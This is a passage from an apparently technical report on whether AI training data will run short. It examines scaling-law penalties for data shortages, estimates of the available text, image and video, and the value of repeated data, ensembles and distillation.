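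The three sets of constants give similar limits on the shortage a developer can make up for. The limit is 7.1 with the corrected constants and 8.5 with each of the other two. The amount of data the milestone needs varies more, from 15 times today's amount with Qin and colleagues' fit to 29 times with the corrected constants and 43 times with the original ones. Small differences in the exponents compound when a forecaster extends them over a thousandfold increase in compute. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a modified version and found that their predicted ideal ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of 100 at frontier scale. For a forecast several years ahead, the data requirement is therefore a larger source of error than the exchange rate between compute and data.

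### Choosing a formula for the trade-off

A forecaster who doesn't want to build a full scaling law into a model could use a simpler function. The easiest option is a constant multiplier, which raises the compute requirement by the same factor whatever the size of the data shortage. A slightly more complicated option is a penalty that grows as a power of the shortage. The Chinchilla law belongs to a third family, functions with limited substitution, in which compute can make up for part of a shortage but never all of it. The strictest option is to take the minimum of compute and data, so that progress depends only on whichever is further behind.

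In the next table, the first three formulas give the same delay when usable data is 7.5 times today's amount. As a result, the constant multiplier is 3.8, and the growing penalty is almost exactly equal to the shortage.

| Formula | Delay with 7.5× data | Delay with 5× data | Delay with 4× data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Penalty equal to the shortage | 0.8 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
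| Limited substitution (Chinchilla law) | 0.8 years | 2.4 years | unbounded |
| Strict minimum | until data reaches 29× | until data reaches 29× | until data reaches 29× |

A forecaster who had measured the penalty only at a roughly fourfold shortage could not choose among the first three. The growing penalty is too high for small shortages and far too low for large ones. At a twofold shortage, it doubles the compute requirement, while the Chinchilla law adds about a quarter. At a sixfold shortage, it multiplies the requirement by six, while the Chinchilla law multiplies it by 75.

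Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the strict minimum. At one, the extra compute needed to make up for missing data grows as a power of the shortage but is always finite. At any value in between, some shortages are too large for any amount of compute to offset. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give an elasticity of about 0.74 between model size and data, which is close enough to one that a small data shortage takes little extra compute to offset.

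Later experiments with scarce data point to a lower value. Xu and colleagues proposed a scaling law called SoftQ, which adds a parameter, ρ, that sets how sharply the scarcer input limits the result. A very large ρ turns the law into a strict minimum. On their 20 combinations of model size and dataset, SoftQ's typical error in loss was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. When they fitted both laws to the smaller datasets and predicted results for the largest, SoftQ's error was 0.006 and Chinchilla's was 0.031.

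SoftQ adds a size term and a data term, then raises the sum to a power. The power changes the loss but not which combinations of model size and data give equal losses, so the penalty formula still applies with SoftQ's exponents. The elasticity is just under 0.6, and the limit falls from 7.1 to about 2.5. A second set of runs, from another research group, gives a limit of about 1.7. These figures are rough because they are based on compute being proportional to model size times distinct tokens, while the runs used many passes over very small datasets. The figures still suggest that compute may replace data less easily than the Chinchilla law implies. The law that Huang and colleagues fitted, in which the larger error term dominates, allows even less substitution.

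Limited substitution is the best default of the four. It assumes that a mild shortage takes little extra compute to offset and that compute can replace only so much data. A forecaster can also vary the elasticity to see how much the forecast date depends on it. A constant multiplier is good enough if the shortage will clearly stay below about three. The strict minimum suits shortages of coverage, where the data contains nothing that could teach even a larger model the missing skill.

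### How far the numbers can be trusted

Most of the penalty table lies outside the range where anyone has tested the formula. The run with a quarter of the usual data has only 0.27 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues had five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute. They didn't know why, and left the five runs out of their fit. Any shortage above about 3.7 also means fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The larger penalties in the table therefore come from a formula that worked badly on the most similar runs available, and the true penalties are probably higher.

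Videau and colleagues examined this weakness more systematically, using 404 published training runs and 134 of their own. They found that the Chinchilla formula is accurate when model size and data are balanced, but off by several percent when they are most out of proportion. In the example with a quarter of the data, the total loss is 1.97 and the size term has to fall to 0.030, so an error of only 1.5% in the predicted loss is as large as the entire size term.

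They traced the error to the formula's assumption that model size and data affect the loss independently. In the runs they studied, a larger model helps more when it also has more data. Their modified law, which allows for this, cut the average error in predicting larger models from 1.48% to 0.47% on the published runs. Under this law, the amount of data still sets a floor on the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, from 2025, supports the original advice on how to split a compute budget when data is plentiful, but that doesn't make the formula reliable far from the optimal split.

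With very little data, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. Xu and colleagues trained models for a single pass over 100 million tokens, and the loss rose from 4.87 at 72 million parameters to 5.30 at 1.4 billion. Bryant and Liu's scaling law includes this effect, so it gives a best model size for any fixed dataset. When they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. If larger models do worse, a developer can't make up for missing data by adding parameters, and the limit comes sooner than the Chinchilla law predicts.

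Better training methods remove much of this problem. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and adjusted the training settings for each model size. Their largest models needed 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by keeping parameters small. The loss then fell smoothly as the models grew, up to 140 times as many parameters per token as Chinchilla. That is about 0.14 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to a shortage of about 4.4 in the penalty formula. Xu and colleagues used similar methods on their 100 million tokens, and the loss fell from 3.62 to 3.34 over the same range of model sizes where it had previously risen.

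Both groups also trained on the same data many times, whereas the penalty formula assumes a single pass. Repeating data raises the limit, though Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it also adds an overfitting penalty that grows with model size. The limit of seven therefore applies to a developer who responds to a data shortage only by making the model larger.

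Most developers already train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, so they have more room to cut data than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI's table lists Alibaba's Qwen2-72B at 96 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model five times larger could reach the same loss on a fifth of the data with no extra training compute. Increasing model size further could cut the data by a factor of at most about 18, instead of seven. Very large models have less room because they stay closer to 20 tokens per parameter.

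All these calculations also assume that two models with the same loss are equally capable. Qin and colleagues found some support for this in experiments where models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text fell on a single curve relating loss to benchmark results, but their largest model had only 600 million parameters. In one comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, however, a 950-million-parameter model predicted held-out text better than a 700-million-parameter model but did slightly worse on average across 19 language tasks. Average loss is an especially weak guide to rare skills. A model trained on a quarter of the text has seen about a quarter as many examples of a specialised task, and making the model larger might compensate for the missing text when predicting common words but not when doing that task.

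## How much text, image and video data is left?

The penalty for a data shortage depends on its size, and so on how much usable data remains. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that public text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for low-quality pages and some repetition. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on about a ninth of that. Images and video could multiply the supply or barely change it, depending on how many tokens of text an image is equivalent to.

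### The 2022 projection

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of English text and images. They separately estimated the stock of high-quality text, the kind developers normally used to train language models, at about 10 trillion tokens. They treated this text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers.

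They projected demand in two ways. In the first, they extended the past growth of datasets. In the second, they projected how much compute developers would have and used the Chinchilla law to calculate the optimal amount of data for it. The table gives the median date at which each stock would run out, with 90% intervals, in decimal years (2024.5 is the middle of 2024).

| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected compute |
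|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5–2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2–2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4–2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6–2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032–2049.8) |

The researchers warned that these dates assumed no major gains in data efficiency. In a poll, Epoch AI staff gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

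Developers began training on more than 10 trillion tokens almost exactly when projected. Databricks trained its DBRX model, released in March 2024, on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3, released a month later, on 15 trillion. They hadn't run out of good text, because the estimate of supply was too low. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as curated collections, and there are far more of them.

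### Counting the text on the web

For the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index, which Google doesn't publish. They chose 100 words, ranging from common to rare, and measured what share of pages in a large web sample contained each one. They then looked up how many results Google reported for each word. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages.

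"Will we run out of data?" gives a median estimate of 250 billion pages in Google's index, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough, since Google's ordinary search page reported only about half as many results as the programming interface used for the estimate. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, 250 billion pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion tokens.

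Internet users uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding earlier years in proportion to the number of users gives a total of 3,100 trillion. This total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit against which to check estimates of the public web's size.

They then adjusted the raw total for text quality and repeated training. Based on filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the remainder by up to five because developers can train on the same text more than once. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

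So the 300 trillion tokens aren't all distinct text. Keeping 10% to 40% of the indexed web leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens, and keeping the same share of Common Crawl leaves only 13 to 52 trillion. A developer that hasn't collected much beyond Common Crawl is therefore much closer to the limit than one would expect from the 300 trillion figure.

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the increase since 2022 in their estimate of the stock of high-quality text to two findings. They raised the estimate fivefold because filtered web text proved useful for training, and another two to five times because repeating data did too. Together, these changes raised it from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. Some of the increase may also come from counting other languages, since only about 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English.

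### When developers would use it all

The 2024 paper again projected demand in two ways, and gave each equal weight. The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take them past a quadrillion by 2030. The other projection starts from compute. If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule and the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D together give

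D = √(20 × C / 6).

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then use about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach that scale and use up the stock in 2028 (80% interval: 2026 to 2032).

The interval for the date is fairly narrow, even though the estimate of the stock is very uncertain, because demand grows quickly. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about two and a half years longer. The growth of the web matters even less. Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear. Even if the web grew by 20% a year, twice the top of the researchers' range, for ten years, the extra text would meet only about one more year of growth in demand.

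Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. The researchers calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The output would be comparable to the amount of text in Common Crawl.

### Overtraining

The 2028 date assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, but most train smaller models on more data than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Researchers call this overtraining, although the model keeps improving.

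Suppose a developer trains a model one third the compute-optimal size. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, it can reach the same loss as the compute-optimal model by training on 6.3 times as much data, which takes 2.1 times the training compute. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is then about 19 times the compute-optimal ratio. Each token it produces takes a third as much compute, and this saving offsets the extra training compute once the model has produced about five times as many tokens as the compute-optimal run would have trained on. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that is 6.6 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, and at that rate they would produce that many tokens in less than two months.

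Villalobos and colleagues built a simple economic model to estimate how far developers would take this. In it, a developer has a fixed amount of compute for training and running an AI model, and demand rises when the AI model improves or its price falls. When demand responded only moderately to price, the most profitable ratio of training data to model size was close to the Chinchilla rule. When demand responded more strongly, the ratio was five times higher, and if customers were also very sensitive to quality, it was about 100 times higher at the scale of the largest runs in 2024. Whether developers run out of text or compute first could therefore depend partly on how sensitive their customers are to price.

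Overtraining by a factor of five means using about 2.2 (√5) times as much data for the same training compute, which moves the date when the stock runs out from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would have moved it to 2025.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have raised the ratio of data to model size about as much as the overtraining projections suggested, but their datasets have not grown to match. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The next table shows the token counts used in some of these ratios, mostly from technical reports and other disclosures collected by Epoch AI, with the last row from DeepSeek's report.

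| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 trillion | 484 |
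| DeepSeek-V4 (larger model) | 2026 | 33 trillion | about 670 |

The number of training tokens grew more than tenfold in the about two years from Chinchilla to Llama 3, then stayed between 15 and 18 trillion for over a year in the models listed here. If it had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion, it would have reached about 66 trillion by the start of 2026, twice what DeepSeek-V4 used.

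The ratio kept rising because developers switched to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. It trained on about 16 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 22. Both are close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20, although that rule was fitted to models that use every parameter for every token.

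The table may understate demand, because developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the size of their datasets and may well use more. But a disclosed token count can include repeated and machine-written text, so the amount of distinct human writing may be smaller. The slowdown may have occurred because developers ran short of good text, because they decided that better filtering was worth more than extra volume, or because some lacked the compute for a larger run.

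Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, keeps the estimated stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. It estimates that datasets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year, and still finds that the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030. Growth could slow, it adds, because reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, needs much less human data. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date for using up natural text, around 2029, and argues that developers will by then also struggle to fund further growth in compute.

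These dates look somewhat early if the disclosed datasets are representative. Those datasets grew by roughly 35% to 60% a year between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4, depending on which date in 2026 is used for DeepSeek-V4. At that pace, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens between about 2031 and 2034. If growth returned to 2.4-fold a year, they would reach that size about two and a half years after DeepSeek-V4.

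### A data limit measured in FLOP

In 2024, Epoch AI also asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It calculated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow, with 80% intervals.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
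| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The power limit assumes that the best-supplied developer could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts from data centres across the United States. The main obstacles to chip supply were advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Latency, the delay while chips finish one step and exchange results before starting the next, limits how many steps fit into a training run of at most nine months. The researchers expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

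The forecast expresses the data limit in FLOP but treats it as a separate constraint, because the overall result depends on the lowest of the four limits. To convert tokens into FLOP, the researchers again assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which makes compute proportional to the square of the data and so magnifies any uncertainty about the data. Their estimate of usable data ran from about 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, a factor of 50, which becomes a factor of roughly 3,000 in FLOP. The researchers called data the most uncertain of the four limits.

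Which limit developers would reach first also depends on images and video. The researchers put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The run they expected in 2030 would need about 800 trillion. With text alone, developers would reach the data limit around 2029, before the end of the trend the study found feasible. The study's data limit was higher because it assumed images and video could roughly triple the supply of data, which would allow a run about ten times larger.

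Sparse models could lower the limit again. In a note, the researchers estimate that if such models need about 20 tokens for each parameter, including the inactive ones, they would use up the data at a tenth of the compute or less. The researchers set this aside because nobody understood well how sparse models scale. Most of the leading open models are now sparse, and the ratios for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are close to 20. If compute grows fourfold a year, a limit ten times lower would be reached about 20 months sooner, and text alone would then run out in about 2028.

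Other adjustments would raise the estimate. The study leaves out synthetic data and treats the data limit as a hard stop, even though developers could still train larger models on the same data. The limit is better understood as the point where extra compute starts to bring smaller gains than the Chinchilla law predicts when data is plentiful. By contrast, a developer without enough power or chips can't do the larger run at all.

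### Converting pictures into tokens

To add images and video to a stock of text, a forecaster needs to know how many images and videos exist and how many tokens each counts as. The number of images and videos is uncertain, but the number of tokens per image is much more uncertain.

Epoch AI estimated that there are about ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video. It based the video estimate on YouTube, which had about 14 billion videos with an average length of around ten minutes. It assumed that the rest of the internet doesn't have much more video, because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues used the same figure to assume that YouTube has about 7% of all video, which makes the total about 14 times larger.

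Estimates of how many text tokens an image is worth vary even more widely. An earlier experiment found that a 32×32-pixel image adds about as much information to its caption as two or three words. Chameleon, a model that handles both text and images, turns a 512×512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens, while OpenAI charged the price of 255 text tokens for GPT-4o to process an image of that size. The most compact method that Epoch AI cites represents a 256×256-pixel image with 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each of those tokens carries 11 bits, compared with 16 for a typical text token, so the image is equivalent to about 22 text tokens.

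Epoch AI's central guess is that an image or a second of video is worth 22 tokens, with a range of 2 to 290. At 22 tokens each, 20 trillion images and seconds of video come to 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text on the indexed web. The total would be 40 trillion at the low end of the range and 5,800 trillion, more than ten times the text, at the high end. Images and video could therefore be negligible or the main source of data, depending on this one poorly known number.

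The 2024 paper used a similar 30 tokens and gave totals of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. Multiplying the video inputs it describes gives about 4,000 trillion, three times the published total, but this difference is well within the uncertainty.

These methods all measure how compactly a program can store or describe an image, not how much a model learns from it. Consecutive frames of video are usually almost identical. The speech in a video may be the most useful part for a language model. Even if someone were talking the whole time, transcripts of ten trillion seconds of video, at about three tokens a second, would come to 30 trillion tokens, which is about the size of DeepSeek-V4's dataset.

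Audio without video adds less. Epoch AI estimated that 500 billion to a trillion seconds of it are public, including music and podcasts. At just under 100 tokens a second, that is 50 to 100 trillion tokens. But almost all of those tokens encode how the recordings sound, and transcripts of the same audio would come to at most three trillion tokens.

One advantage of video over text is that people can quickly make more of it. Manufacturers produced about seven billion image sensors in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 1,000 times as much video as the web holds. Most of it would show nothing of interest, but a developer that needed footage of a particular kind of work could record it without waiting for others to post it online.

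The raw volume of scientific data can be misleading. Astronomy and genomics produce about 10¹⁸ tokens of data each year at face value, far more than text, images and video together. But much of the genetic data is repetitive, because at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people. Epoch AI estimated that removing the duplication would shrink the world's genetic and protein databases to tens of trillions of tokens.

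### Whether images and video improve reasoning

Even a good estimate of the number of image and video tokens wouldn't show how much text they can replace, because their value relative to text can depend on what the model is learning. Suppose there are 440 trillion of these tokens, and each is worth a tenth of a text token for learning to reason. They would then add the equivalent of 44 trillion text tokens, less than a tenth of the indexed web. For learning to recognise objects, the same tokens might be worth far more than text.

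Training on images uses compute that could otherwise go to text. While a developer still has fresh text, images are worth including only if they improve the model at least as much as text would for the same compute. Once the fresh text runs out, images only have to be more useful than the alternatives, such as training on the same text again. Images and video could therefore become a useful source of data for language models even if they are never as good as fresh text.

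There is some evidence that training on several kinds of data together helps. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), which found some synergy between text and other kinds of data when the mix was even. Epoch AI also mentions results in which models trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on only one, possibly with a larger benefit at larger scale. But the researchers thought there was too little research on transfer between types of data to be sure that it would help, and warned that it might do little for reasoning.

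Developers' use of images at the time also suggests that they valued text more than images. Images made up 10% to 40% of the training data of models that handled both text and images, mostly so that the models could understand and produce images. The largest model trained only on images used about a hundredth of the compute of leading language models. Developers would have to train on far more image data than text to extend the data supply as much as Epoch AI's 2030 estimate assumes.

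A year later, *AI in 2030* gave a more optimistic estimate of the amount of data. It suggested that images, video and audio might increase the public stock tenfold or more, though it based this on how existing models convert images into tokens. It also noted that models did worse on questions about images than on questions about text, even when the image questions were simpler. It forecast that developers would use much more visual data to close that gap, but said it was unclear whether they would keep adding it afterwards.

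The case for video is stronger when the available text leaves out what a model needs to learn. Footage of a plumber at work can show a model things that nobody has written down, even if it does little to improve the model's algebra. A forecaster interested in robots or physical work should therefore give video much more weight than one interested in automated mathematics. Epoch AI's estimate hides this difference because it adds all the tokens together.

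### Private and licensed data

People write a great deal that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook alone holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, that closed platforms as a whole hold around 1,000 trillion, and that messages sent through apps such as WhatsApp make up another 1,000 trillion. The last two figures are rough. For closed platforms, the researchers divided the amount of text on each of four sites by that site's share of web traffic, and the resulting estimates ranged from 140 trillion tokens based on Reddit to 3,000 trillion based on Facebook.

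Using all of this text would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half, and the researchers doubted that developers could do so. Training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also likely to be worse than ordinary web pages, and it belongs to several competing companies, so no single developer could train on all of it.

Developers have had more success with published work. Epoch AI's 2030 study lists licensing agreements between OpenAI and Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media. The researchers didn't expect copyright to reduce the total supply of text much, because most individual authors would find it hard to prove that a developer had used their work, or to pay for a lawsuit. Book publishers and newspapers are better able to sue, and their text is among the best available, so copyright may reduce the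 quality of training data more than its quantity.

Licensing deals also matter more for quality and coverage than for volume. *AI in 2030* expects specialist data to become more valuable as models improve. Examples include difficult software problems whose solutions a program can check, and code in languages with few public examples. The paper also suggests that developers will have less reason to collect information that a model can look up.

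## What is repeated data worth?

A developer who has trained on all the available data can train on it again. For the first few passes, this works almost as well as having more data, so making up for a mild shortage takes little extra compute. Later passes add less and less, and the total benefit levels off at a ceiling that extra compute can't raise. Researchers disagree about how high the ceiling is and whether it falls as models and datasets grow. For a model with a trillion parameters, their formulas give ceilings that differ by more than a factor of ten.

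### The first measured exchange rate

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters, and some were trained for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. In the largest comparison, one model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size was trained four times on 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. In a similar comparison with 4.2 billion parameters, average scores on 19 language tasks didn't drop noticeably until the models were trained for more than about four passes.

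The researchers assumed that a model learns a fixed share of the information in a token each time it sees it, which leaves less to learn the next time. From this they derived a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D_eff is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated dataset. U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at 15.4. When R is small, D_eff is close to the total number of tokens the model sees. As R grows, D_eff approaches 16.4 × U. The first pass accounts for U of that, so the extra passes are worth at most R* × U fresh tokens.

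The table shows the compute penalty, calculated with this formula, for a developer who keeps the model the same size and repeats data to make up for a shortage. With a fourfold shortage, the developer needs 4.3 passes over the data, which take 8% more compute than a single pass over four times as much data. The last column shows the penalty under the Chinchilla law for making a single pass with a larger model instead.

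| Shortage | Passes over the data | Penalty for repeating | Penalty for a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 1.08 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 35,000 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | no solution |
| 15 | 38 | 2.5 | no solution |
| 16.4 or more | no solution | no solution | no solution |

Repetition requires much less compute than the alternative, but the estimates in the lower rows are too optimistic for ordinary training settings. The formula can't describe a run in which another pass over the data makes the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most such runs before fitting the formula, and it still predicted a much lower loss than they measured for models trained for 44 passes.

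Their full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that would suit the distinct data. With that discount, the penalty for a fourfold shortage rises from 1.08 to about 1.4, and the largest shortage that repetition can make up for falls from 16.4 to about 8.5. Lovelace and colleagues traced the discount to the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from other researchers' runs and which fit their own single-pass runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the discount almost disappeared.

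The estimated ceiling also varies from fit to fit. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their own models and got an R* of 7.8 with ordinary training settings and 14.0 with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation. They got 23.8 when they fitted it to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, including ones with up to 64 passes.

### When repetition does harm

A model overfits when it memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Lovelace and colleagues describe this with a separate term. They count every repeated token as if it were fresh and then add a cost to the loss. In the simplest version of their law, the cost is

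P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and R is again the number of extra passes. The cost grows with each pass and with the number of parameters per distinct token. They fitted it to 81 runs on repeated data, with models of up to 500 million parameters and up to 16 passes. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

P depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. Raising weight decay tenfold cut P by about 70%. The higher weight decay made single-pass training worse, so it is worth using only when a developer is short of data and has compute to spare. With 250 million distinct tokens, the two settings gave about the same loss at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the loss was 0.13 lower with the higher weight decay.

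The overfitting penalty also changes how a developer should use extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting more of it into extra passes over the data than into a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues' law implies the opposite once compute is plentiful. They tested both recommendations with 500 million tokens of data and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The larger model that their law favored, with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, reached a loss about 0.09 lower than a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes.

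All these experiments repeat the whole dataset evenly, but a developer may want to repeat only the best data, which can be riskier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a study by Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made models significantly worse. The order of repetition also matters. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared runs that used every token equally often. Finishing all the repeats of one part of the data before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. By their formula, four ordinary passes over a quarter of the compute-optimal amount of data raise the loss by only about 0.01.

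### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model can get when data is fixed but compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and the best result was 3.75. With much stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

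Ensembles did better still. In an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately, each with a different random starting point and data order, and averages their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the extrapolated limit for any single model. The estimated loss fell to 3.17 as both the number of models and the size of each went to infinity. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The largest ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much data.

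An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. The researchers avoided this with distillation, which trains one model on another's output. They generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained a single new model of that size on a mixture of the generated text and the original data. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Even training a new model on text from just one model of the same size helped, as long as the mixture still included the original text.

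Saving data this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models in the largest ensemble made 16 passes over the data, as the researchers' rule for choosing settings suggests, training them all took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model on about 21 billion fresh tokens, roughly 100 times the data the researchers had, but they got the benefit of just under four times the data.

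Kim and colleagues argue that the gain will persist as datasets grow. They repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of loss against data for each recipe. The curves fell at almost the same rate towards almost the same floor. If the rates and floors are equal, one recipe needs a constant multiple of the other's data to reach the same loss at every scale.

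This is the best argument for expecting data efficiency to keep improving along with compute, but it depends on very precise fits. The estimated floors ranged from 1.89 to 1.96. At 10 trillion tokens, the standard recipe's curve would be only about 0.14 above its floor. An error of 0.07 in one of the floors would be half the improvement still possible from more data, and could erase the fivefold advantage or make it much larger.

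The researchers also tried the method on an already trained model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three maths tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of the gain came from better training settings. Using smaller batches, without repeating any data, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion tokens didn't use smaller batches.

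### Contests and other training methods

The research company Q Labs runs NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest on the same question. Entrants train on a fixed 100 million tokens with no limit on compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) used a setup based on the contest to test whether extra compute stops helping. Under Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the lowest loss from training on 100 million tokens was 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute raised the loss. Baron and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for each combination of model size, data and passes, and added ensembles. Their loss was 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

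So the point where compute stops helping depends partly on the training method. But if loss falls with data at about the rate Kim and colleagues measured, that tenfold increase in compute reduced loss only as much as about 25% more data would have.

Another option is to change what the model has to predict. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, so the model gets a different prediction task each time it sees the same text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes a scaling law for training these models on repeated data, motivated by the view that data will limit AI progress while compute will be effectively unbounded. In 2025, Ni and colleagues and, separately, Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that diffusion models beat next-token models when data is scarce.

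Xu and colleagues reproduced that result with 100 million tokens and models of 257 million parameters. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two models are roughly level, and most of the diffusion model's reported advantage seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly regularised model.

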